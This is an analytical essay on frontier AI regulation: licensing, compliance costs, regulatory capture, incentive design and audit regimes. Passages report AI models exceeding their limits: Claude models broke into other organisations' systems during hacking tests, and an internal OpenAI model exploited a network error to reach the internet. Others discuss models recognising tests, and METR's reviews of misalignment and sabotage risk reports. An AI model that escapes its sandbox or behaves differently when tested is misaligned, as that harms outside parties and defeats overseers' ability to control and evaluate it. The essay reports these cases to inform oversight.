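California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compared in October 2026. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York gives them 72 hours. Neither California nor New York requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

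The European Union does not require permission before a model's release either, but it can act after it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026). The Commission must apply a published law, and developers can challenge its decisions in court.

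### Comparison with a trucking certificate

| | Trucking certificate before 1980 | US federal arrangements, 2026 | California, New York and EU laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must apply | New carriers of regulated goods between states | Nobody by law; in practice, makers of the most capable closed models | Nobody, but large developers must publish or report |
| Test | The public needs a service that no existing carrier provides | Hacking ability on a classified test; no public standard for release | No test before release |
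| Rivals' objections | Formal protests, often successful | No procedure, but a rival's report led to a withdrawal | No formal right to block a release |
| Incumbents' advantage | Certificates for firms already operating in 1935, and protection from newcomers | Large developers know the rules and others do not | Large firms bear fixed costs more easily |
| Resale value | 15 to 20 percent of the yearly revenue it brought in | None | None |
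| Time | Months or longer if carriers protested | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access; 13 days for GPT-5.6 | No wait |

The most important difference between trucking licences and AI release approvals is the grounds for refusal. The ICC could refuse a trucker because existing carriers already offered a similar service, but nothing known about the federal framework lets officials refuse a model because a similar one is on sale. If anything, a similar model already on sale is a reason to approve the new one, since the new one adds less danger.

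The framework may even put the leader at a disadvantage. If officials define "state-of-the-art" relative to the best models on the market, a company that matches last year's leader needs no review. The grandfather clause in trucking, by contrast, favoured established carriers.

Rivals' objections are a closer parallel. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, but it also develops its own. There is no evidence that Amazon wanted the withdrawal, and a competitor's engineers can be excellent testers. But a developer that can get a rival's product taken off the market by reporting a minor fault has a strong reason to look for one, much as railroads had reason to protest truckers' rates. Anthropic has proposed scoring each way around a model's safeguards by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it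 into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Officials could reduce the problem by publishing a minimum score and ignoring reports that fall below it.

Secrecy gives incumbents a different kind of advantage. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials briefed only a handful of companies on the framework, and that others may stay out because they know too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that only big companies have read the rules. Small developers cannot design a model to pass a test without knowing what it requires. Truckers, by contrast, knew what they had to prove and could challenge a refusal in court.

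Early access to a model can also give customers an advantage. If a bank gets a new model a month before its competitors, it can repair its software or build a new service first. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the order does not define who counts as a trusted partner, although early access could matter a great deal to companies that compete by adopting technology quickly. Early access is the part of the system most likely to create regulatory rents.

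Approval for a single AI model has no resale value because customers will probably replace the model within a year. A developer's licence would last longer, and a company could acquire it by buying the developer. But if any competent applicant could get a licence, no buyer would pay more for one than the cost of qualifying plus the profit lost while waiting. A licence could become as valuable as a trucking certificate only if the government limited the number of licences or set requirements that newcomers could not realistically meet.

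### Fixed costs of compliance

A fair safety test can still favour large companies, because much of its cost does not depend on a company's size. Suppose a law requires each developer to employ 40 safety specialists at $300,000 each, pay outside testers $5 million, and spend $3 million on computing and lawyers, for a total of $20 million a year. The table shows the effect on three companies whose profits before compliance costs are 10 percent of revenue.

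| Yearly revenue | Profit before compliance | Cost as a share of revenue | Profit after compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $5 billion | 0.04% | $4.98 billion |
| $1 billion | $100 million | 2% | $80 million |
| $50 million | $5 million | 40% | Loss of $15 million |

A company breaks even at $200 million of revenue ($20 million divided by 0.10). Truck insurance burdens small firms less disproportionately, because a carrier with one truck insures only one truck.

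The cost of compliance would probably not reduce the number of frontier developers. If a company already spends $25 billion a year on research and training, compliance adds less than a tenth of one percent. The cost matters much more for start-ups that adapt an open-weight model or publish a small one, and therefore for the competition that limits what frontier companies can charge.

Computing may be a small part of the cost of safeguards. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, for automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. That would cost about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour. Expert staff are harder to get than computing. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards in the month before launch by moving people from other teams, which a start-up with 30 employees cannot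 do.

California avoids most of the problem by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million of yearly revenue. At $500 million, the $20 million in the example is 4 percent of revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A small company, or one that gives its models away, could build a model with serious hacking ability and remain exempt from those duties. A government could cover such companies without driving them out of the market by testing the models itself, but taxpayers would then pay for the testing.

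### What a 30-day delay costs

A delayed AI model costs customers less than the delays to new telephone services that Hausman studied, because they can keep using the previous model. A rough estimate of their loss is

loss = b × S × d / 365

where S is the yearly spending that would move to the new model, b is the extra benefit per dollar compared with the old model, and d is the delay in days. Suppose S is $50 billion. If customers would gain an extra 20 cents per dollar, a 30-day delay costs them about $820 million. The developer also loses sales to its rivals, but that is mostly a transfer from one company to another.

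The delay is worthwhile if it lowers expected harm by more than customers lose from it. The table shows the break-even reduction in the probability of an accident, in percentage points.

| Extra benefit per dollar (b) | Customers' loss from 30 days | Needed reduction if the accident costs $20 billion | Needed reduction if it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $0.2 billion | 1 point | 0.02 points |
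| 20 cents | $0.8 billion | 4 points | 0.08 points |
| 50 cents | $2.1 billion | 10 points | 0.2 points |

A review reduces the probability of an accident only if the model has a dangerous flaw, the reviewers find it, and the company fixes it. Suppose one model in ten has such a flaw, reviewers find half of them, and each unfixed flaw has a one in five chance of causing an accident. The review then lowers the probability by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one percentage point. That barely justifies the wait if the accident would cost $20 billion and customers gain little from the new model, but easily justifies it if the accident would cost as much as a pandemic.

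Both the costs and the benefits could be smaller than this. A developer can do its own testing during the government's review, so 30 days of government access may delay the release by less than 30 days. The benefit mostly disappears if attackers can get the same ability from another model. A delay may still help defenders, because trusted partners can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before criminals have it. OpenAI objects that everyone else has to wait, including other defenders. This objection is strongest when attackers already have a comparable model.

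The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, is concerned that 30 days may be too short to identify the risks and that developers can decline to take part. A fixed period suits tests for known dangers, such as hacking ability, better than a search for unknown ones. Basing each model's wait on the results of a first test would cause less delay than making every model wait for the longest period.

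### The capture argument

Stigler's theory predicts that large companies will support rules that cost their rivals more than themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, said in 2018 that rules might be harder for a smaller company to follow, but that "a larger company like ours inherently just has the resources". Nick Gillespie recalled the remark in Reason in June 2026 and argued that consumers would pay for the new controls on AI.

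Writers on the left share some of this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* claims that Amodei, who had just published a policy framework, wants to write Anthropic's own rules. On the right, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that regulation would entrench the company. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", a charge that another Washington Examiner article repeats.

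The companies give other reasons. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. It adds that customers need to know whether they can rely on a model. OpenAI wants a repeatable process instead of a new negotiation for each release. An article in Lawfare describes AI risk as a collective action problem, like the race between two developers. In such a race, a company could sincerely want a rule that binds every developer, including itself.

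A company that sincerely wanted such a rule would make the same public statements as one that wanted to hurt its rivals. The rules a company supports are better evidence of its motives. Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law, which is hard to explain as an attempt to keep out start-ups because the law puts its main duties on companies of Anthropic's size. Anthropic's support for restrictions on exporting AI chips fits the capture argument better, because those restrictions hurt Chinese competitors, although there is also a security case for them.

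Some of the largest lobbying efforts have tried to prevent rules. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a stricter California safety bill, which the governor vetoed. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to a group on the other side.

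For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, or to rules that favoured some goals over others. The form of influence they mentioned most often was the companies' power to set the agenda, ahead of direct advocacy. The interviews don't measure how often capture happens, but they suggest that a captured AI regulator could require very little of companies, as well as protect established ones in the way the Interstate Commerce Commission protected established truckers.

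The events of 2026 support parts of both views. The Commerce Department took away Anthropic's two best products, so Anthropic had not captured it. But Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks while officials developed the executive order's approach, and OpenAI worked with them on the framework. Large developers therefore helped shape rules that smaller ones could not read. The large developers also bear most of the burden of those rules, as long as open models stay outside the framework.

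The Lawfare article proposes self-regulatory organisations like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police one another under federal supervision. Such organisations would give regulators access to the companies' expertise and could spread the cost of testing across the industry. But an AI body would need a narrower antitrust exemption than trucking's rate bureaus had, limited to testing for safety and sharing information about dangers. If its members could also agree on release dates, they could use safety as a pretext for limiting competition.

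## What a regulator can know and control inside an AI company

The release approvals of 2026 apply when a company is ready to offer a model to someone else. Before that, the company can use the model in its own research for months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and a system called Model 2, which in July 2026 was used only inside the company and was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Rules on the internal use of such models, computing power for safety work, security or safety staff would govern decisions that outsiders cannot see, so a regulator would have to get most of the facts from the company. Price regulators have the same difficulty learning a company's costs, and economists have worked out what it takes to overcome it.

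### Paying for an honest report

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) studies a regulator that sets a monopolist's price when only the company knows its cost per unit. If the regulator set the price equal to whatever cost the company reported, a company with a cost of $1 would report $2 and keep the difference.

Instead, the regulator announces in advance a price and a fixed payment for every cost the company might report. Baron and Myerson showed that the best price is

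p(c) = c + (1 − α) × F(c) / f(c)

where F(c) is the chance that the cost is c or less, f(c) is the probability density at c, and α is the weight the regulator gives to a dollar of profit compared with a dollar of benefit to customers. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $1 and $2. Then F(c) is c − 1 and f(c) is 1. If the regulator gives no weight to profit, the price is c + (c − 1), or 2c − 1.

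The table shows this calculation for a product of which customers buy 4 − p million units. A negative fixed payment means the company pays its customers a rebate.

| Company's cost | Price | Units sold | Profit on sales | Fixed payment | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $1 | 3 million | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| $1.50 | $2 | 2 million | $1 million | −$0.25 million | $0.75 million |
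| $2.00 | $3 | 1 million | $1 million | −$1 million | $0 |

A company with a cost of $1 earns the most by reporting it truthfully. If it reported $1.50, it would make $2 million on its sales and pay the $0.25 million rebate, leaving $1.75 million. The regulator has to let it earn $2 million because a low-cost company can always report a high cost, and will do so unless it earns at least as much by telling the truth.

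The high prices shrink the sales on which a low-cost company could profit by exaggerating its cost. They also prevent some worthwhile sales, since a product that costs $2 and sells for $3 loses customers who would gladly pay $2.50. If the price always equalled the reported cost, the company with a cost of $1 would have to earn a profit of $2.5 million. Averaged over all the possible costs, the higher prices lose about $0.17 million of benefit but save customers about $0.33 million in profits paid to the company.

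### Price caps and cost reimbursement

Regulators can usually see what a company spent, but not how hard its managers tried to spend less. Many payment rules have the form

R = a + (1 − b) × C

where R is what the company receives, C is what it spends, a is a fixed amount and b is the share of any saving that it keeps. If a and b are both zero, the regulator reimburses costs. If b is 1, the company gets a fixed amount whatever it spends, as under a price cap.

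Suppose a company's costs could be anywhere between $80 million and $120 million, and its managers could cut them by $10 million with effort they would make for $4 million. If the regulator reimburses all costs, the managers gain nothing from the cuts and don't try. They would make the cuts under a fixed payment, but it has to be $114 million to keep the highest-cost company in business, which covers its remaining $110 million in costs and $4 million for the managers' effort. The lowest-cost company would spend $70 million and gain $40 million after allowing for effort. If the regulator instead pays $59 million plus half the company's costs, the managers still make the cuts because they keep $5 million of the savings, and the lowest-cost company's gain falls to $20 million.

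Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed that a regulator can do better still by offering a menu of contracts. Efficient companies pick a contract that lets them keep a large share of any saving, and others pick one closer to reimbursement. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, used this idea in its 2004 review of local electricity networks. A company that asked to spend about what Ofgem's consultants had forecast could keep a larger share of any saving than one that asked for much more.

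British price caps let a network company's average price rise each year by inflation minus a number X, which the regulator fixed for about five years. With inflation at 3 percent and X at 2, the average price could rise by 1 percent. Some companies saved money by letting service get worse, because the cap covered only the price. From 2002 the regulator therefore added targets for the number and length of power cuts, with rewards for beating them and penalties for missing them. This fix was workable because power cuts happen often enough to count.

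### What partial controls miss

A company can respond to a control by changing something the control does not cover. Airlines with fixed fares added flights, and cable companies with capped prices dropped channels. When the pricing formula let cable companies charge more for a regulated package with more channels, some instead added cheap channels that few people watched. Rose concludes from cable that a simple instrument such as a price cap works badly on companies that can adjust many things at once.

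Banks did the same with risk. International rules required them to hold about $8 million of capital for every $100 million of ordinary loans. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks moved loans to separate entities that borrowed from investors, and promised to repay the investors if the money ran short. The rules required far less capital for these promises than for the loans, and sometimes none. When investors stopped lending in 2007, the losses fell on the banks, which had set aside little capital to cover them.

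Several AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who favours private governance, points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that many of these thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models. Those models became much more capable through further training of an existing model, which rule-writers had not anticipated, so a company could have fallen outside the rules without trying to evade them. A limit on releases could similarly lead a company to keep its best model for internal research, where it might pose a different and less visible risk.

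### Risks the company has not found

In Baron and Myerson's problem the company knows its own cost, but an AI company often does not know how dangerous its model is. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that regulators' lack of knowledge goes beyond the usual shortage of technical staff in government. Regulators can buy a car and crash it, and can use public physics and chemistry to predict how a changed design would behave. There is no comparable science for frontier models, and most of what is known about them is held inside the companies.

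Anthropic's search for its own accidents illustrates both problems. In July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting records for the evaluation group METR, it noticed transcripts that the scan had missed and found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. For months, a regulator that asked Anthropic for a complete list would have received an incomplete one, even though the company answered honestly.

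Companies may also have a financial reason not to look for flaws. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. A thorough search costs $2 million, and finding the flaw would force a delay that costs $100 million. If the flaw exists and nobody finds it, the company's own expected loss from an accident is $20 million, because most of the harm falls on others. On average, searching costs the company $12 million and not searching costs it $2 million. A rule that punishes companies only for flaws they know about would strengthen the incentive not to search. A better rule would require the search and treat a flaw that the company found and reported much more leniently than one that somebody else discovered. Anthropic searched and published the results, so companies do not always act on this incentive, but a regulator cannot count on that.

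Hadfield would start with registration. Developers would have to give the government confidential details of their most advanced models before deploying them, including the computing power and data used in training, the tests performed, and the known abilities and risks. A developer would not have to prove anything, unlike a trucker applying for a certificate. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, so suspending a registration could quickly take a model off the market. The government would need to publish its grounds for suspension, or registration could become the kind of discretionary licence that critics saw in the events of June 2026. Registration at deployment would also miss models that never leave the company.

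### Four kinds of rule

The table compares four ways to regulate internal choices.

| Design | What someone must measure | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Required inputs, such as a fixed share of computing power for safety | Total computing power, and which work counts as safety | Relabel ordinary work; run experiments of little value |
| Performance standards | Accidents, or results on tests that predict them | Train for the test; change the model afterwards; choose a flattering way to count |
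| Management plans with audits | Whether the company followed its own plan | Write an undemanding plan; revise it when it becomes inconvenient; choose a friendly auditor |
| Competing private regulators | Whether each private regulator's clients are safe | Move to the most lenient regulator |

#### Required inputs

Computing power is much easier to measure than risk, so a rule that reserved part of it for safety would spare the regulator from estimating risk. But the regulator would still have to decide what counts as safety work. Suppose a law reserves 20 percent, and a company already uses 5 percent for research into monitoring and control and 15 percent for training models to follow instructions, which makes them both safer and easier to sell. The company could comply without changing anything by classifying both as safety work.

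OpenAI's experience suggests that even a voluntary promise can be hard to assess. In July 2023 the company promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very capable AI. The promise did not cover later purchases, so if capacity tripled, the same amount would be less than 7 percent of the total. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that much, citing people familiar with the team.

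A strict definition of safety research would bring back the waste that Averch and Johnson described. A fifth of Anthropic's commitments for computing capacity to 2030 is more than $20 billion a year. If the law reserved that much for safety researchers and they could not use it well, the company would have to run pointless experiments to comply. Minimum staff numbers are also a weak requirement, since a company can change job titles more easily than it can hire experts. Examining what happens when safety staff object to a launch would be more useful, and an auditor could do this through records and interviews.

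Requiring specific measures makes most sense in security, where engineers know much about which measures work and an inspector can check whether they are in place. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), Lorica, a data scientist generally cautious about new regulation, considers training security the least controversial of the current proposals. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards, which include cutting off live internet access and adding several layers of isolation. A law could require measures like these, as trucking law requires working brakes. It would need regular updating, because a company that has taken every required measure has no legal reason to go further.

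#### Performance standards

A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the company. Hadfield's examples include a rule that a model must not raise the risk of a bioweapon above what existing tools allow, and a limit on how often chatbots make things up. Such rules let companies find the cheapest way to comply, but they work only if someone can measure the result.

Frequent failures are measurable and catastrophes are not. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the highest rate that is still plausible, with 95 percent confidence, is roughly

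3 / n

To show that an agent breaks out of its test environment less than once in a million tasks, a company would need to run it on about 3 million realistic tasks without an escape. Nobody can run 3 million realistic trials of a pandemic, so the regulator has to use a substitute, such as how well the model answers questions about viruses. That score may rise or fall without the danger changing much.

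A company could also meet almost any target for its rate of break-ins by choosing which transcripts to count. Anthropic's first scan found three break-ins in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The final scan counted four in 481 million, or one in about 120 million. The lower rate doesn't show greater safety, because the final scan included many kinds of work in which a break-in was much less likely.

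Test results can also mislead a regulator. A company can train a model on problems like those in the test, and Hadfield notes that outsiders who can use a model only through the company's public interface cannot easily tell whether the company later changed it. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. AI models can recognise tests without anyone programming them to, and Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its own risk estimate.

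#### Management plans and outside reviews

When a regulator can neither specify the right actions nor measure the result, it can require the company to write a plan and follow it. Hadfield calls this management-based regulation and says it works in areas such as food safety, where people understand the risks well. She objects that in AI it leaves private companies to decide how much risk the public should accept.

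Plans suit internal use of unreleased models better than the alternatives. A ban on AI systems that improve AI would have to say whether a coding agent that tunes a training program counts, and Lorica doubts that anyone has a definition a regulator could enforce. Another proposal would require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model in its own research. Lorica argues that public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to research tools and training systems. It would also expose the public to any risks first. Requiring a company to assess each internal model before it helps develop its successor seems more practical, provided that someone other than the company judges the assessment.

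Anthropic's risk reports are the most developed example of such assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) put the risk of catastrophe from the company's misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with an internal review and one by METR. METR has reviewed parts of two later reports, under different conditions.

| METR's review | What METR could see | What it concluded |
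|---|---|---|
| AI doing research and development (February 2026 report) | The report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (August 2026 report), published in October | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | The risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
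| AI doing research and development (August 2026 report), published in November | The internal version and extensive non-public data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the first in the table, reached a conclusion about the strength of the argument, which did not mean that METR thought the risk was high. The October review, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, is the most informative about what an outsider can establish. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they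 thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, that becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. The terms were better in November, when Anthropic could redact non-public information but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's finding about the threshold also shows a weakness of plans that companies write for themselves, because the August report included an updated version of that threshold. A regulator would want to approve such an update before it took effect, even though it may well be an improvement.

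Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study of the AI agents they use internally, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An evaluator with access to four developers can compare them to judge whether one company's monitoring is unusually weak, just as price regulators compare similar utilities to judge which have high costs for good reason.

#### The White House Accord

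On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as their designers intended, and to prevent their tools from getting into other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Accord combines company controls and internal monitoring with outside audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord is "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), and leaves room for later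 legislation.

The president then set up a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December the task force agreed deadlines with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and an independent committee of its board is to have met to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

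Much of this vocabulary comes from financial auditing, but a financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules that someone else wrote. AI auditors have no such rules yet, and Hadfield describes current methods of attacking a model to find its weaknesses as largely ad hoc. The question the Accord sets them is also narrow, because a model that writes excellent hacking code on request may be working as its designers intended.

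Each company will hire its own auditor, and there is good evidence that this can make audits less accurate. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported many readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories then polluted less. The task force could adopt the same arrangement for AI audits without settling the harder questions about what to measure.

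Audits also need consequences for violations. A company gains by ignoring its plan if the saving exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. California's 2025 law caps fines at $1 million per violation. If auditors detect a quarter of violations, the expected fine is at most $250,000, which would not deter a company that stood to save $5 million. The Accord has no fines, so it relies on companies' concern for their reputations and on the threat of legislation.

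#### Competing private regulators

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose regulatory markets. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to turn them into technical requirements. Every AI developer would have to choose one of these regulators and obey its rules. Competition would push the regulators to find cheaper and better ways to test models, and could attract money and staff that a public agency could not. Clark's company would be among those regulated. The proposal has a precedent in the body that polices American stockbrokers, but that body has no competitors, and Hadfield says its federal supervisor does not judge it by outcomes.

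Under Ball's voluntary version, a developer that met a private body's standards and passed its yearly audits would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. The protection would not cover reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or harm from the company's own use of a model, such as an escape from a test environment. Ball argues that courts are poorly suited to setting standards of care for a technology this general. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and only about half of the money from American injury lawsuits reaches the injured.

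Unlike a telephone company, which does not listen to calls, an AI company processes every request to its own service and can refuse some of them. This difference weakens the comparison between the two. Removing liability removes one of the company's reasons to be careful, so the private regulator would have to supply another. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the liability protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage.

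Both designs have to prevent a race to the bottom, such as the one in which savings associations flourished in the states with the loosest rules. Lorica gives the example of credit rating agencies, which banks paid to rate mortgage securities before the financial crisis. Many bad securities got top grades. Hadfield and Ball both rely on the government to withdraw a lax regulator's licence. Under Ball's plan, every company that regulator had certified would then lose its protection.

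Whether that is enough to deter companies from choosing a lenient regulator depends on the savings, the risk of disaster and the value of the protection. Suppose a lenient regulator saves each of its four clients $30 million a year, and each client has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a disaster that ends the regulator's licence. Each company then has about a 4 percent chance a year of losing its protection. If the protection is worth $500 million to a company, the expected loss is about $20 million a year, so companies choose the lenient regulator. If it is worth $1 billion, the expected loss is about $40 million and they avoid it.

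Hadfield argues that a government can judge private regulators by their results without understanding the technology. This is convincing for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to compare. For rare catastrophes, a lenient private regulator and a strict one could both have perfect records for years, and the government would learn which was which only after a disaster. To tell them apart sooner, it would have to inspect their methods, which requires much of the expertise it was trying to do without. Inspecting a few licensed regulators that must share their data would still be easier than inspecting every developer.

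### Regulating the company instead of the model

Each of these designs must define whom it covers. Ball thinks the model is a poor basis for deciding this, because today's frontier model is ordinary within a year or two and companies adjust their models almost weekly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company instead. Duties would apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research and development passed a threshold, such as $1 billion, and would cover its security, internal use of models and other practices as well as individual releases.

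Regulating companies above a spending threshold covers internal choices much better than release approval does, since a company cannot avoid the rules by keeping a model internal. Spending is also harder to misstate than risk, because investors, lenders and tax authorities already check the accounts. A start-up that adapts an open-weight model would be exempt from costs it could not afford.

A company could still try to stay below a spending threshold. If the threshold were $1 billion, three affiliates that each spent $400 million would escape it unless the law counted them together. A large company could also pay an outside laboratory to do the riskiest work. Merger and tax laws address similar avoidance by adding up companies under common control, and an AI law could also count research that one company pays another to do. Like California's revenue threshold, a spending threshold would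 miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, so a government would still need some rule based on what a model can do.
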